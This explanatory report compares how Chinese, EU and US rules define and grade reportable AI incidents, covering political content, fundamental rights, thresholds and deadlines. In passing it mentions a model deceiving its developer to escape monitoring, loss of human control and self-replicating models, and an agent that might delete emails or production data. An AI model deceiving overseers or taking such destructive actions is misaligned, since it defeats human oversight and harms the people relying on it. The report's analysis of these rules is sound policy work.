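# What counts as an AI incident: how Chinese, EU and US definitions differ on political content, rights and physical damage

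## What an incident definition decides

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an artificial intelligence (AI) system leads to a listed harm, such as an injury, a power cut or a discriminatory decision. China, the European Union and some US states now require companies to report certain incidents to a public authority, but their lists of harms differ. Chinese rules include political content, meaning output about the state, its leaders, its history, elections or public order. EU law includes breaches of fundamental rights, while the US state laws centre on death, injury and catastrophic loss.

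In October 2023, shares in the Chinese AI company iFlytek fell by 10% after social media users said one of its study tablets had produced an essay calling Mao Zedong "narrow-minded" and "intolerant", according to Reuters' *Shares in China's iFlyTek tumble after reports AI-powered device criticised Mao*. Reuters could not verify the account. Two years later, China's cybersecurity standards body issued an emergency-response guide whose ten incident categories include "content security breaches", according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Such an essay would be an incident under that guide, but it would not fit any category in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models (very capable general-purpose models, which laws usually define by the computing power used to train them).

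### The parts of a definition

A complete reporting rule specifies a triggering event, a causal link to an AI system, a list of harms and a reporting threshold, which is how severe or widespread a harm must be before anyone has to report it. It also specifies who reports, to whom and how fast. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) breaks a reporting duty into an addressee, a trigger, a timeframe and a consequence for failing to report. It finds that ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, though two of those, France and Germany, rely on EU law.

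Some harms have no triggering event. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, ran ten cases through an eight-step procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response. Sudden, severe events with an identifiable AI cause presented few problems, but slow harms were difficult to assess. For example, OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. No single conversation may be serious enough to report, and the overall harm has no start date. Gomez and colleagues call this a "standing condition" and argue that regulators should watch for abnormal changes in its rate, as banks do with fraud losses.

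Drafters also have to decide how close a link to require between the AI system and the harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts submissions from anyone, includes alleged harms where an AI system "is implicated", a loose test that *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) quotes from the database's editorial guide. A strict test would count only harms that would not have happened without the AI. For cumulative harms, Gomez and colleagues found that this cannot be determined at the level of a single interaction. The AI's role is also uncertain in the iFlytek case, for a more ordinary reason. The company's chairman reportedly said that a supplier had provided the offending content for a trial. If the tablet only displayed text that somebody else had written, China would still have a content problem, but perhaps not an AI incident.

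An incident definition also lists the categories of harm that count, and it can set a separate reporting threshold for each. Some thresholds are described in words, such as the EU AI Act's "serious harm to a person's health", which Gomez and colleagues criticise because developers have no way to measure seriousness. SB 53 uses numbers to define a catastrophe, which Gomez and colleagues report as more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. These numbers are easy to check, but a cyber breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people would fall below both thresholds.

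*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares who must report an incident, and how fast, under the main laws. A developer in California has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's deadlines for a "serious incident" range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The choice of reporter matters because no one sees everything. For example, a developer may notice that its model gave someone help with a weapon but never learn whether anyone got hurt. Automated monitoring does not solve this problem either. In one analysis of generative AI cloud services that the paper cites, people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of the incidents.

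All of these choices depend on what the reports are for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) distinguishes systems that help an industry learn from its failures from systems that hold companies to account. Few systems do both, since a company that expects a fine has reason not to report incidents. A government that wants to learn can therefore use a long list of harms and make reporting voluntary, while one that wants to punish companies will probably need a shorter, more precisely defined list.

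### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The most influential general wording comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. The United States and most EU countries belong to it; China does not. Its staff members Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. They define an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, "directly or indirectly", to at least one of these harms:

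- injury or damage to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws "intended to protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights";
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

This definition is broad. A system that works as its makers intended can cause an incident, and so can a person who misuses it. Because the definition covers intellectual property, an incident can happen before anybody has used the product. Perset and Aranda give the example of a developer who infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material. The definition also covers labour rights, so harms to workers can count even when nobody is injured.

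A *serious AI incident* covers the same four groups of harm but sets a higher threshold: a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure, a serious breach of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Several small incidents can together count as a serious one. Perset and Aranda aligned this definition with the draft EU AI Act, but the EU text does not mention communities, labour rights or intellectual property rights. They left "serious" undefined because "each jurisdiction may define it differently".

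An *AI hazard* is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" but has not yet done so. A self-driving car running a red light at an empty junction is a hazard, and the same car hitting a cyclist is an incident. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, while Wei and Heim classify them as incidents and reserve "hazard" for a flaw in the system itself. The AI Incident Database also accepts "near harm" events. These differences make counts from different sources hard to compare. Laws vary too. SB 53 mostly requires a death or an injury, but a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can be reportable before it has hurt anyone, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

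The OECD's categories leave room for interpretation. Hate speech and disinformation belong under rights. Damage to an election belongs under infrastructure if the country classes elections as critical infrastructure, and otherwise under harm to communities. Two governments could therefore both follow the OECD's text and file the same fake video under different headings.

The word "communities" can be read broadly. The OECD's monitor, which collects news reports of incidents, has an entry titled *Chinese Children's AI Watches Spout Offensive and False Content* (2024), about smartwatches that insulted Chinese people's intelligence, slandered Mao and denied the Nanjing Massacre. The entry classes this as an AI incident, citing harmful stereotypes and possible damage to social cohesion and individual dignity. An AI system wrote that explanation, and the OECD does not present it as its official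 view. A Chinese official could record the same incident for the slander of Mao alone, so both records would include it, but for different reasons.

### Whose loss counts

Anyone who writes a list of harms has to decide whose losses count. An injury is a loss to a person, discrimination is often a loss to a group, and Chinese standards also include losses to the state. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated one of these standards. It notes that some of the standard's 30-odd risks, such as algorithmic bias, are familiar internationally, while others, such as guidelines on how to answer questions about China's political system and history, are specific to China's tightly censored internet. A definition also needs a threshold for how large a loss must be to count as an incident.

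Someone also has to choose what the definition covers. The OECD drew on an expert group with four co-chairs, one each from the European Commission, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the White House science office and the Jozef Stefan Institute, a Slovenian research centre. Their list might well have been different if a Chinese regulator had taken part.

In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) study classifications ranging from nursing work to race under apartheid, and argue that "each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another." They consider this unavoidable and call it "not bad, but dangerous". One of their examples is the US government's decision in 1997 to let people choose more than one race in official statistics. Multiracial families had marched on Washington for the change, but many African-American and Hispanic civil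 rights groups opposed it because they feared losing distinctions on which policy depended.

Microsoft warns security teams that if their classification has no category for a kind of AI harm, staff will file it under "other" and the pattern will be missed. Similarly, a law that counts only deaths and large losses leaves out breaches of workers' labour rights by their employer's software, which clearly belong in a database that follows the OECD's list.

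A list of harms can also be seen as a practical tool that implies no ranking of values. Some of the evidence for this view comes from Bowker and Star themselves, who cite the anthropologist Allan Young's observation that psychiatrists use the categories of their diagnostic manual to communicate with colleagues and accounting departments, though they often do not believe in them. People could likewise use a harm list simply to group similar events. The OECD's list does not rank health above copyright, and the AI Incident Database hosts several classifications at once, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

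Sidhu and colleagues separate taxonomies, which sort incidents after someone has collected them, from definitions, which fix legal obligations. A database can hold five taxonomies at once, but a company with a reporting deadline has to decide whether to report. The practical view therefore seems right about labels in a database and weaker about the list in a statute, where an omission has consequences. Even in a statute, though, an omission may reflect either a government's values or only the difficulty of measuring a harm. Emotional dependence and loss of dignity, for example, are hard to measure, and Gomez and colleagues found that existing severity scales don't cover them well.

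### Three reasons an event goes unreported

Even when an AI system has plainly caused a loss and someone has noticed, there may be no AI law that requires a report. There are three common explanations, and they imply very different things about the government concerned.

The government may not recognise the loss as a harm, as with the Mao essay in California. SB 53 might not cover iFlytek's tablet for other reasons too, for instance if the model behind it were too small to count as a frontier model. But even if a frontier model wrote the same essay, SB 53 would not require its developer to report it.

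Another law may cover a harm that an incident definition omits. SB 53 does not list discrimination, but a lender whose AI system rejects applicants because of their race still violates the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Other rules may also require reporting. Wei and Heim examined nine US industries with established incident reporting, including nuclear power, rail and healthcare, and an AI failure in one of these could be reported to a regulator without any AI law. Excluding a field needs more care, because the drafter may not provide for it anywhere else. Gomez and colleagues tested their procedure on a case of military AI targeting. The second step, which defers to existing legal exclusions, removed the case before anyone had assessed the harm.

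A harm can also be on the list but fall below the threshold. A legislator might set the threshold at more than 50 casualties to spare a small office from thousands of minor reports, without thinking that 50 are acceptable. Whether a recognised harm reaches the threshold can also depend on how an authority counts it. At the peak of an episode involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, users were generating about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that one such image would score two or three on a five-point severity scale, and that the millions together would score four or five. An authority that assessed the images one at a time could therefore miss the episode, even if it accepted that each image did harm.

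Only non-recognition of a harm clearly shows a difference of values. Where another law covers the harm, two governments may both object to it but assign it to different offices. Thresholds are harder to interpret because they reflect both a view of how much loss matters and judgements about cost, staffing and what companies can measure. Telling these explanations apart requires reading the rest of a country's law as well as its AI statute.

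### Alignment targets

An alignment target is the set of values, rules or interests that an AI system should follow. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) shows that a system might follow its user's instructions, the intentions behind them, the user's real interests, or the moral beliefs of a society, and that people who disagree about values also disagree about who has the right to choose among these. If a pupil asked for an essay critical of Mao and got one, the system would have followed its user's instructions but failed by the standard the Chinese state would set.

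## China: harm to political security and social order counts

The Chinese state objects to essays like the one on Mao because of a general view of public order, which it sets out in the opening articles of its internet laws. The stated purposes of the 2016 Cybersecurity Law, reprinted in Lanzhou University's handbook of internet rules, *网络安全法规摘编手册* (2021), are to protect "cyberspace sovereignty", national security, the public interest, and the lawful rights of citizens and organisations. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI opens with a similar list.

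### The official case

Chinese officials do not present state security and citizens' welfare as competing goals. In the national security doctrine that Xi Jinping announced in 2014, the people's security is the purpose and political security is the foundation. Political security mainly means the security of the Communist Party's leadership and of the socialist system. The Center for Strategic Translation, which translates Chinese policy documents into English, has published a chapter titled "Persevere in Placing Political Security in the Predominant Position".

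The argument is that people can work, study and exercise their rights only in a country that holds together, and that the Party's rule holds China together, so content that weakens the Party puts everyone at risk. Most governments would accept the first premise, but the second is much more contested. People in China cannot lawfully test it by campaigning for a different system, because that can count as subversion.

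Officials also argue that false content can cause large-scale harm. Li and Hallin, in the *International Journal of Communication*, discuss Yang and Qin, who worked for a Beijing online marketing company and faced charges of fabricating stories and disrupting social order. Some of the rumours concerned the Yongwen train accident, a fatal collision in 2011, and others concerned Guo Meimei, a woman connected to the Red Cross Society of China who flaunted her wealth online. The rumours caused a public outcry, and an official could fairly describe them as the work of professionals exploiting a disaster. But the Red Cross was already facing allegations of corruption, so the outcry may also have reflected existing distrust. Generative AI strengthens the official argument, since a chatbot can repeat one falsehood to millions of users.

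The last argument for China's definition is that each state should decide for itself what counts as a harm. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, calls for respect for national sovereignty and for suppliers of AI products to obey the laws of the countries they sell to. On this view, China may count political content as a harm and California may leave it out, and neither owes the other an explanation. This is a reasonable reply to a foreign government, but it does not help a Chinese citizen who objects to the limits, because a state's right to decide does not show that it has decided well.

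### Categories from 2007

China's AI incident categories are older than its AI rules. They go back to the Standardization Administration of China's *Guidelines for the category and classification of Information security incidents* (2007), a cybersecurity document that sorted incidents into seven categories, such as malware and equipment failure. One category, the "information content security incident", covered the use of a network to spread content that endangers national security, social stability and the public interest. Chinese regulators use the term "information content security" to mean keeping unlawful or harmful content out of circulation.

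The 2007 document divided these content incidents into four types:

- incidents that violate the constitution, laws or administrative regulations;
- discussion of social matters that creates a sensitive "hot spot" of online opinion and reaches a certain scale;
- organising people, or inciting them to assemble and march;
- other content incidents.

The second type did not require a falsehood or a breach of the law. Ordinary argument about a public matter could qualify once it became sensitive and large enough. Under the general definition, an incident either harmed an information system or had a negative effect on society, so content could cause an incident even when all computers worked properly.

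A revised standard, GB/T 20986-2023, has ten incident categories. *Preparation guidelines for government departments' information security emergency plans* (2025), a draft local standard from the Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation, lists them with their sub-types.

| Category | Examples of sub-types |
|---|---|
| Malicious programs | Viruses, ransomware, cryptocurrency-mining malware |
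| Network attacks | Phishing, denial of service, web page tampering |
| Data security | Leaks, theft, data poisoning, invasion of privacy |
| Information content security | Reactionary propaganda, promotion of terrorism, pornography, false information, infringement of rights, spam, online fraud |
| Equipment and facility failures | Technical faults, physical damage, radiation interference |
| Operating violations | Abuse of permissions, operator error, copyright violations |
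| Security weaknesses | Software vulnerabilities, faulty configuration |
| Abnormal behaviour | Unusual access or traffic |
| Force majeure | Natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies |
| Other | Anything that fits nowhere else |

The content category now mostly covers material that many countries restrict, such as fraud and the promotion of terrorism. It no longer includes the types that referred to opinion hot spots and marches. But "reactionary propaganda" comes first on the list, and the Beijing text does not define it. In Chinese political vocabulary, "reactionary" describes opposition to the Party and its revolution, so whether the new category is narrower than the old one depends on how officials apply the word.

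### A binding duty to stop, correct and report

The Cyberspace Administration of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) are the rules that apply most directly to a chatbot's answers. Seven government bodies issued them jointly, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, but not companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public.

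Article 4, which sets the rules for content, forbids output that incites the subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system, or that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) summarises the article as requiring models to uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination, deal fairly in commercial settings, respect individual rights, and be adequately transparent and reliable.

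Under Article 14, a provider that discovers unlawful content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report to the authorities. If someone uses the service for illegal activities, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep records, and report the activity too.

The article does not use the word "incident" and sets no reporting threshold. A company must report even a single unlawful answer it discovers, whether or not anyone read it or suffered a loss. Taken literally, this would require a company whose filters catch thousands of forbidden answers a day to report all of them.

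The iFlytek case became public about two months after the Interim Measures took effect. If a generative model in the tablet wrote the essay, Article 14 would cover it. If the tablet only displayed a supplier's text, the Measures might not apply, but China has separate rules on online content, however it was produced.

### An advisory guide to emergencies

The guide that the standards committee TC260 issued in September 2025 is advisory. It classifies incidents by the method in section 5.1 of GB/T 20986-2023, according to LexisNexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025). The ten categories in the table above therefore also apply to generative AI, and the kinds of content incident defined in 2007 now count as AI incidents, with little change in principle.

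The title of Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) reflects one reading of the guide, that it is about controlling content, though the consultancy acknowledges that the guide addresses a range of risks. Zhang and colleagues note that it covers AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models and hidden backdoors. Much of the guide therefore deals with risks other than political content.

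The guide ranks incidents at four levels. MLex reports that the ranking takes account of how important the affected services and data are and how serious the business losses are. The December 2024 draft named the levels "particularly severe, severe, moderate, and general", according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Level 1 is the most severe in Chinese incident rankings.

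The final version of the guide calls for immediate reporting of incidents at every level except the lowest (Level 3 and above), according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025). Those at the lowest level go through routine reporting. Companies can therefore respond at once to a widely shared fake announcement and handle a single bad answer routinely, a distinction Article 14 does not make. But the guide is advisory, so it cannot release companies from a duty in a binding regulation.

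The guide also recommends preparing for incidents with response teams, regular drills, automatic alerts and keyword libraries. Zhang and colleagues say it calls for real-time monitoring of what users type and what models produce. This monitoring could catch a request for malware or a question about a banned political subject, depending on which keywords the company puts in the library.

### Reports within hours

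A second binding instrument, the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* (available in English from China Law Library), covers all kinds of cybersecurity incidents, including those at AI companies. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and applies to network owners and managers and to companies that provide services over networks.

The deadlines are much shorter than California's 15 days. An operator has one hour to report an incident that affects critical information infrastructure, such as power or transport systems. Bodies under central government agencies have two hours, and everyone else has four. A company that cannot yet explain the incident may send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. It must also file a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident.

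Under the rules, late, false or incomplete reports that cause significant harm bring heavier penalties, while a company that took appropriate precautions and reported properly may receive a lighter penalty or none. Global Times' *China releases document for soliciting opinions on management of cybersecurity incident reporting* (2023) described the draft's official purpose as standardising reports and reducing losses from incidents.

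The 2007 definition required either damage to a system or harm to society, but the newer one requires both. An incident must harm networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them, and must "result in negative impacts on the nation, society, and economy", in the translation by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). A chatbot that gives a forbidden answer while working normally may therefore not cause a reportable cybersecurity incident, because nothing has damaged the system. GB/T 20986-2023 has the same definition but still lists content incidents, which the definition may not cover.

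An annexed guide turns the definition into numbers. *网络安全事件分级指南*, the version attached to the draft rules of December 2023, normally places an incident in the highest grade if it meets any one of a list of conditions. They include:

- a complete outage of critical information infrastructure for at least six hours, or of its main functions for at least 24;
- disruption to water, energy, heating or travel for more than 10 million people;
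- a leak of personal information about more than 100 million people;
- direct economic losses above 100 million yuan, or about $14 million;
- the spread of unlawful and harmful information on an "especially large" scale after someone hacks and alters an important website or platform.

Under the draft, content has spread widely enough if it stays on a home page for six hours or on another page for 24, or if users share it 100,000 times on social platforms or view it a million times. Provincial cyberspace or police authorities can also simply declare that the spread was large enough. The final guide may use different figures.

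Even if a chatbot's answer went viral, it would not clearly meet the draft's content condition, which requires an attack. It might still qualify under a catch-all clause for serious threats to national security or social order. The clearest case would be a hacker altering a major chatbot to spread anti-government slogans. The provider would then have to report under both the Interim Measures and the cybersecurity rules. If the model produced the same slogans on its own, Article 14 of the Interim Measures would apply, but the cybersecurity rules might not.

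### Where one person's loss fits

A person who loses their savings to a voice-cloning scam suffers serious harm, but the loss has a negligible effect on the nation, society and the economy. So it is probably not a cybersecurity incident under the 2025 definition, even though GB/T 20986-2023 lists online fraud as a sub-type.

The standards recognise individual losses but rank them low. The 2007 guidelines graded social impact at four levels. The highest involved social upheaval or an extreme threat to national security across most of a province or more. The lowest covered events that did some damage to individual citizens or organisations but had essentially no effect on national security, social order, the economy or the public interest. The Beijing draft uses almost the same words for its Level 4. The 2025 reporting rules apply only to the top three grades, so an incident at this level does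 not have to be reported.

In the Beijing draft, Level 4 also includes leaks of personal information about fewer than a million people, and the defacement of a government website with "reactionary slogans" or improper remarks during a "non-sensitive period". The second example implies that the same slogan would rank higher at a politically sensitive time, so the grade of a content incident can depend on timing as well as on how many people saw it.

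Other Chinese rules give individuals more weight. The industry ministry (MIIT)'s emergency plan for data security, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, includes harm to individuals' lawful rights in its definition of an incident. The Chinese government's grading list for banks and insurers, *数据安全事件分级*, places an individual's financial loss in its third grade if it results from the leak or misuse of sensitive data. The list also names political security among the interests that can put an incident in the top grade.

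A bank customer whose leaked account details led to a theft could therefore be the victim of a Level 3 data incident. Someone tricked by a deepfake of a relative into sending the same sum, with no data breach, would probably have to rely on criminal law. The general cybersecurity rules give priority to the state, but other parts of Chinese law address individual losses.

### Thirty-one risks to test for

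Individual rights are more prominent in the rules for testing models before release. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. An appendix lists the main risks in training data and generated content. Zhang and colleagues count 31 of them, in five groups that closely follow the five demands of Article 4:

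- **Content safety:** output that violates core socialist values, including incitement to subversion.
- **Discrimination:** unfair treatment on grounds such as ethnicity, belief or sex.
- **Commercial fairness:** violations such as the infringement of intellectual property.
- **Individual rights:** harm to a person's privacy, reputation or health, among other interests.
- **Reliability:** answers that are too inaccurate for the service that provides them.

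The standard lists discrimination as a separate group, and it counts privacy as a right that a model can violate even if no data leaks. It also sets quotas of test questions, so the groups affect how models are tested.

GB/T 45654-2025 is formally a recommended standard, but Zhang and colleagues say providers must pass its assessments before offering a model to the public, because the Interim Measures require a security assessment and registration for models that could influence public opinion. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter provisions, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

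A risk on this list is not automatically a reportable incident. If a model gives a discriminatory answer, the developer should have caught the problem in testing, and Article 14 applies if the answer is unlawful. But the draft grading guide sets a threshold of a million views for unlawful content and no comparable threshold for discrimination. China's rules therefore protect individual rights more clearly in model testing than in incident reporting.

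### Weapons, loss of control and physical damage

Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework goes beyond content and cybersecurity. TC260 and CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, published the non-binding framework in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Sheehan and Singer (2025) find that "information content risks" remain a firm priority, but that the new version covers catastrophes much more extensively.

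The framework adds a warning that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and suggests keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. It also discusses the loss of human control over advanced AI and recommends "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Other new passages cover falling demand for labour and defects that spread from open-source models to the products built on them.

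Sheehan and Singer think that the framework mainly addresses Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, even though its publishers also released it in English. They note that TC260 produced a draft plan for technical standards just four months after the first version, and that some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Version 2.0 may therefore foreshadow binding rules. They do not expect content to lose its central place, since control of politically sensitive material has driven China's binding AI rules so far. They also link political control to the newer concern about loss of human control, because an AI system that escaped human control would escape the Party's control as well.

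The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs monitoring and prevention. Two months later, Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the authorities are seriously considering disasters caused by AI, but add that current measures mainly target content and security problems and that preparation for catastrophes is still underdeveloped. They propose adding tests for dangerous capabilities to existing model assessments. A February 2024 version of the testing requirements set a precedent by instructing developers to watch for models that could replicate themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons.

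Ordinary physical damage is a small part of the cybersecurity standards. GB/T 20986-2023 lists "physical damage" as a type of equipment failure. The 2007 document suggests what this means, since its section on equipment failure covers the theft, loss or destruction of hardware and software that an information system needs, and does not mention injured people. The draft grading guide counts the people who lose water or electricity, but its conditions for the highest grade do not include a death toll.

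Chinese law deals with deaths elsewhere. The country's emergency system covers accidents as well as natural disasters, and traffic and product-safety rules apply to cars with or without AI. They would cover a crash like the fatal one in 2025 involving a Xiaomi car with driver assistance. The missing number thus reflects how China divides work between authorities, not a judgment that a death is less serious than a forbidden slogan.

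### Does criticism become an incident?

The main objection to the Chinese categories is that they let a government treat criticism of itself as a safety failure. CSET makes this point about an earlier draft of the testing standard in its introduction to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. It says the draft addresses some cybersecurity concerns but "primarily focuses on" content the Party finds objectionable, including pornography, hate speech, defamation and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* raises a similar concern about a draft standard for training data, which treats material that shows China in an unflattering light as a safety issue.

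The best evidence for the objection is the 2007 guidelines, which counted a sensitive online discussion as an incident in its own right. Article 14 adds to the concern by requiring companies to keep records on users who break the law and to report them. Where the law forbids some political speech, an incident report can also be a report on the user whose question prompted it.

One official reply is that Chinese law separates criticism from incitement and fabrication. Article 41 of the constitution gives citizens the right to criticise any state body or official, but forbids them to fabricate or distort facts in order to defame. On this reading, citizens may write about a failed policy but may not invent a massacre. The distinction is sensible, but terms like "reactionary propaganda" and "harming the national image" do not follow it, since a true statement can also damage a country's image.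 Companies that face penalties also have good reason to block anything doubtful.

Another reply is that the rules also cover terrorism, fraud, discrimination and invasions of privacy, and people in China benefit when companies prevent these harms. This is a good answer to the claim that the rules are only about censorship, but it does not justify the political entries, which a government could remove while keeping the rest.

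Chinese scholars tend to defend the system in more practical terms. Zhang and colleagues cite an article in *Science* by Zhu and others, some of them from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which says China's rules favor innovation and openness because they partly exempt open-source work and phase in new requirements. That argument concerns the burden on developers more than the freedom of users. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, also argue that content rules have already made companies used to testing models, monitoring them and responding quickly, and that regulators could extend these habits to weapons and loss of control. This seems the strongest of the practical arguments because, although the political categories remain political, it gives people who dislike them a reason to value the system around them.

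These replies show that the content category has legitimate uses, but they do not show that criticism falls outside it. The best evidence would be the reports that companies file under Article 14. The official description would look fair if most reports concerned fraud and pornography, while CSET's description would look fair if most concerned questions about leaders and history.

### New rules and proposals in 2026

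An amended Cybersecurity Law came into force in January 2026. Zhang and colleagues note that it adds language on monitoring and assessing AI risks, which gives AI safety a firmer legal basis than standards alone provide. The same month, TC260 published a draft of general principles for using AI safely, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026). Its drafters include centres under the health, education and emergency management ministries, two large state banks, and companies such as Huawei and Xiaomi. Their involvement suggests attention is moving from chatbots to AI in hospitals, schools and finance.

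Chinese regulators have also responded to an AI hazard unrelated to political content. Early in 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that acts on a user's behalf, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Before any catastrophe had occurred, CNCERT publicly warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production data, and central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies.

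China is also promoting its approach to AI incidents internationally. In November 2025, the industry ministry and a Chinese telecommunications group asked the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to start work on incident guidelines for generative AI, according to the ITU's *Proposal to initiate a new work item X.sim-gai* (2025). By August 2026 the work had produced a second revised draft, the ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI* (2026), also from Chinese sponsors. If the final guidelines include information content incidents, other governments will have to decide whether the term covers only harms they already recognise, such as fraud, or also "reactionary propaganda". They could exclude such propaganda under China's own argument from sovereignty.

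## The European Union: a breach of fundamental rights counts

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, counts breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights as incidents. These are the rights in the EU Charter, such as non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. Once the relevant rules apply, a company whose hiring software systematically rejects women will have to report the problem, even if the software has injured nobody and never crashed. The Act has no incident category for content that offends the state.

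### Harm without an injury

AI can seriously harm people without injuring them. A biased hiring filter can keep someone out of work for years, and people who think cameras will identify them may stop going to protests. Neither would be an incident under a law that counts only deaths, injuries and large financial losses.

These harms are also hard to detect. An applicant whom the software rejects because of her sex gets the same email as every other rejected applicant. To discover the discrimination, she would need to know how the software treated thousands of other people, and only the employer and the developer have that information, which they have little reason to publish. By contrast, police, insurers and journalists will look into a fatal crash whether or not the manufacturer reports it. A reporting duty may therefore reveal more about discrimination than about deaths, which is probably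 the best argument for the EU's approach.

Lawsuits cannot easily replace incident reports. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the AI Act gives citizens no right to sue, though they can sue under other EU laws if their rights are violated. But they would first have to suspect a violation. Under the Act, reports go to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. If a report concerns a rights breach, the authority must inform the bodies that enforce rights law, such as equality regulators. Those bodies can then act for people who never knew that anything had happened.

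The reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that never compares how its software treats men and women may have nothing to report.

### A definition from product law

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four groups of harm. Article 73 requires the system's provider, usually the company that developed it, to report such incidents. Both articles follow EU product-safety law, under which manufacturers tell a public authority about dangerous goods and the authority can order a fix or a recall. The closest model is the EU's medical-device regulation, which gives manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if there is a serious threat to public health. The AI Act uses the same three periods.

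Article 73 covers only high-risk AI systems. Some are high-risk because of their purpose, such as recruitment, credit scoring, biometric identification or running a power grid. Others are safety components of products such as lifts and toys. Cars, aircraft and ships have their own safety laws, so a fatal crash involving a self-driving car does not fall under Article 73.

Most chatbots are not high-risk systems either. But according to the law firm Paul Weiss, under draft European Commission guidelines a company cannot avoid that classification with a blanket clause prohibiting high-risk uses if its marketing or documentation makes those uses reasonably foreseeable. A chatbot that its maker advertises for screening CVs could therefore become a high-risk system.

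The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published for consultation in September 2025, gives the most detailed account of what a serious incident means. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to perform as well as described in the provider's documentation. The Commission's examples include misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy and temporary downtime.

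Discrimination does not fit this description well. A hiring system that has learned an employer's past preferences may work exactly as its developers designed it. One of the Commission's examples of a rights breach is a lending model that uses postcodes and so rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods, which is not obviously a deviation. The Commission evidently wants companies to report such systems, but it would need to define "incident" more broadly to make that clear.

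Under the draft, an incident or malfunction causes harm if the harm would not have happened without it. A probable link is enough, and it can be indirect. If software misreads a scan and a doctor relies on that reading to choose the wrong treatment, the software has indirectly caused the harm. But the Commission would exclude harm that results from users' own unexpected errors.

Near misses do not count under Article 3(49), which requires actual harm. An AI hazard, as the OECD defines it, is therefore not reportable under Article 73. The medical-device regulation, by contrast, covers events that might have led to a death.

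### The four groups of harm

A single death counts, and so does serious harm to a person's health. The Commission's list of serious health harms, taken mostly from guidance on medical devices, includes life-threatening illness, a stay in hospital, and lasting or temporary impairment of a bodily function. It also includes psychological disease that keeps someone from significant activities of daily life, so a chatbot-induced psychosis could qualify if the chatbot were part of a high-risk system.

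**Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** The disruption must be both serious and irreversible. It is serious if, for example, it threatens lives, destroys key infrastructure or stops the state from performing a core function. It is irreversible if engineers must rebuild something, if it contaminates water or soil, or if it destroys records that nobody can reconstruct, such as patient data or civil registries. A blackout that left millions without power for a day would probably not qualify if the grid then recovered fully, although any deaths would count separately. China's draft grading guide does not require a disruption to be irreversible.

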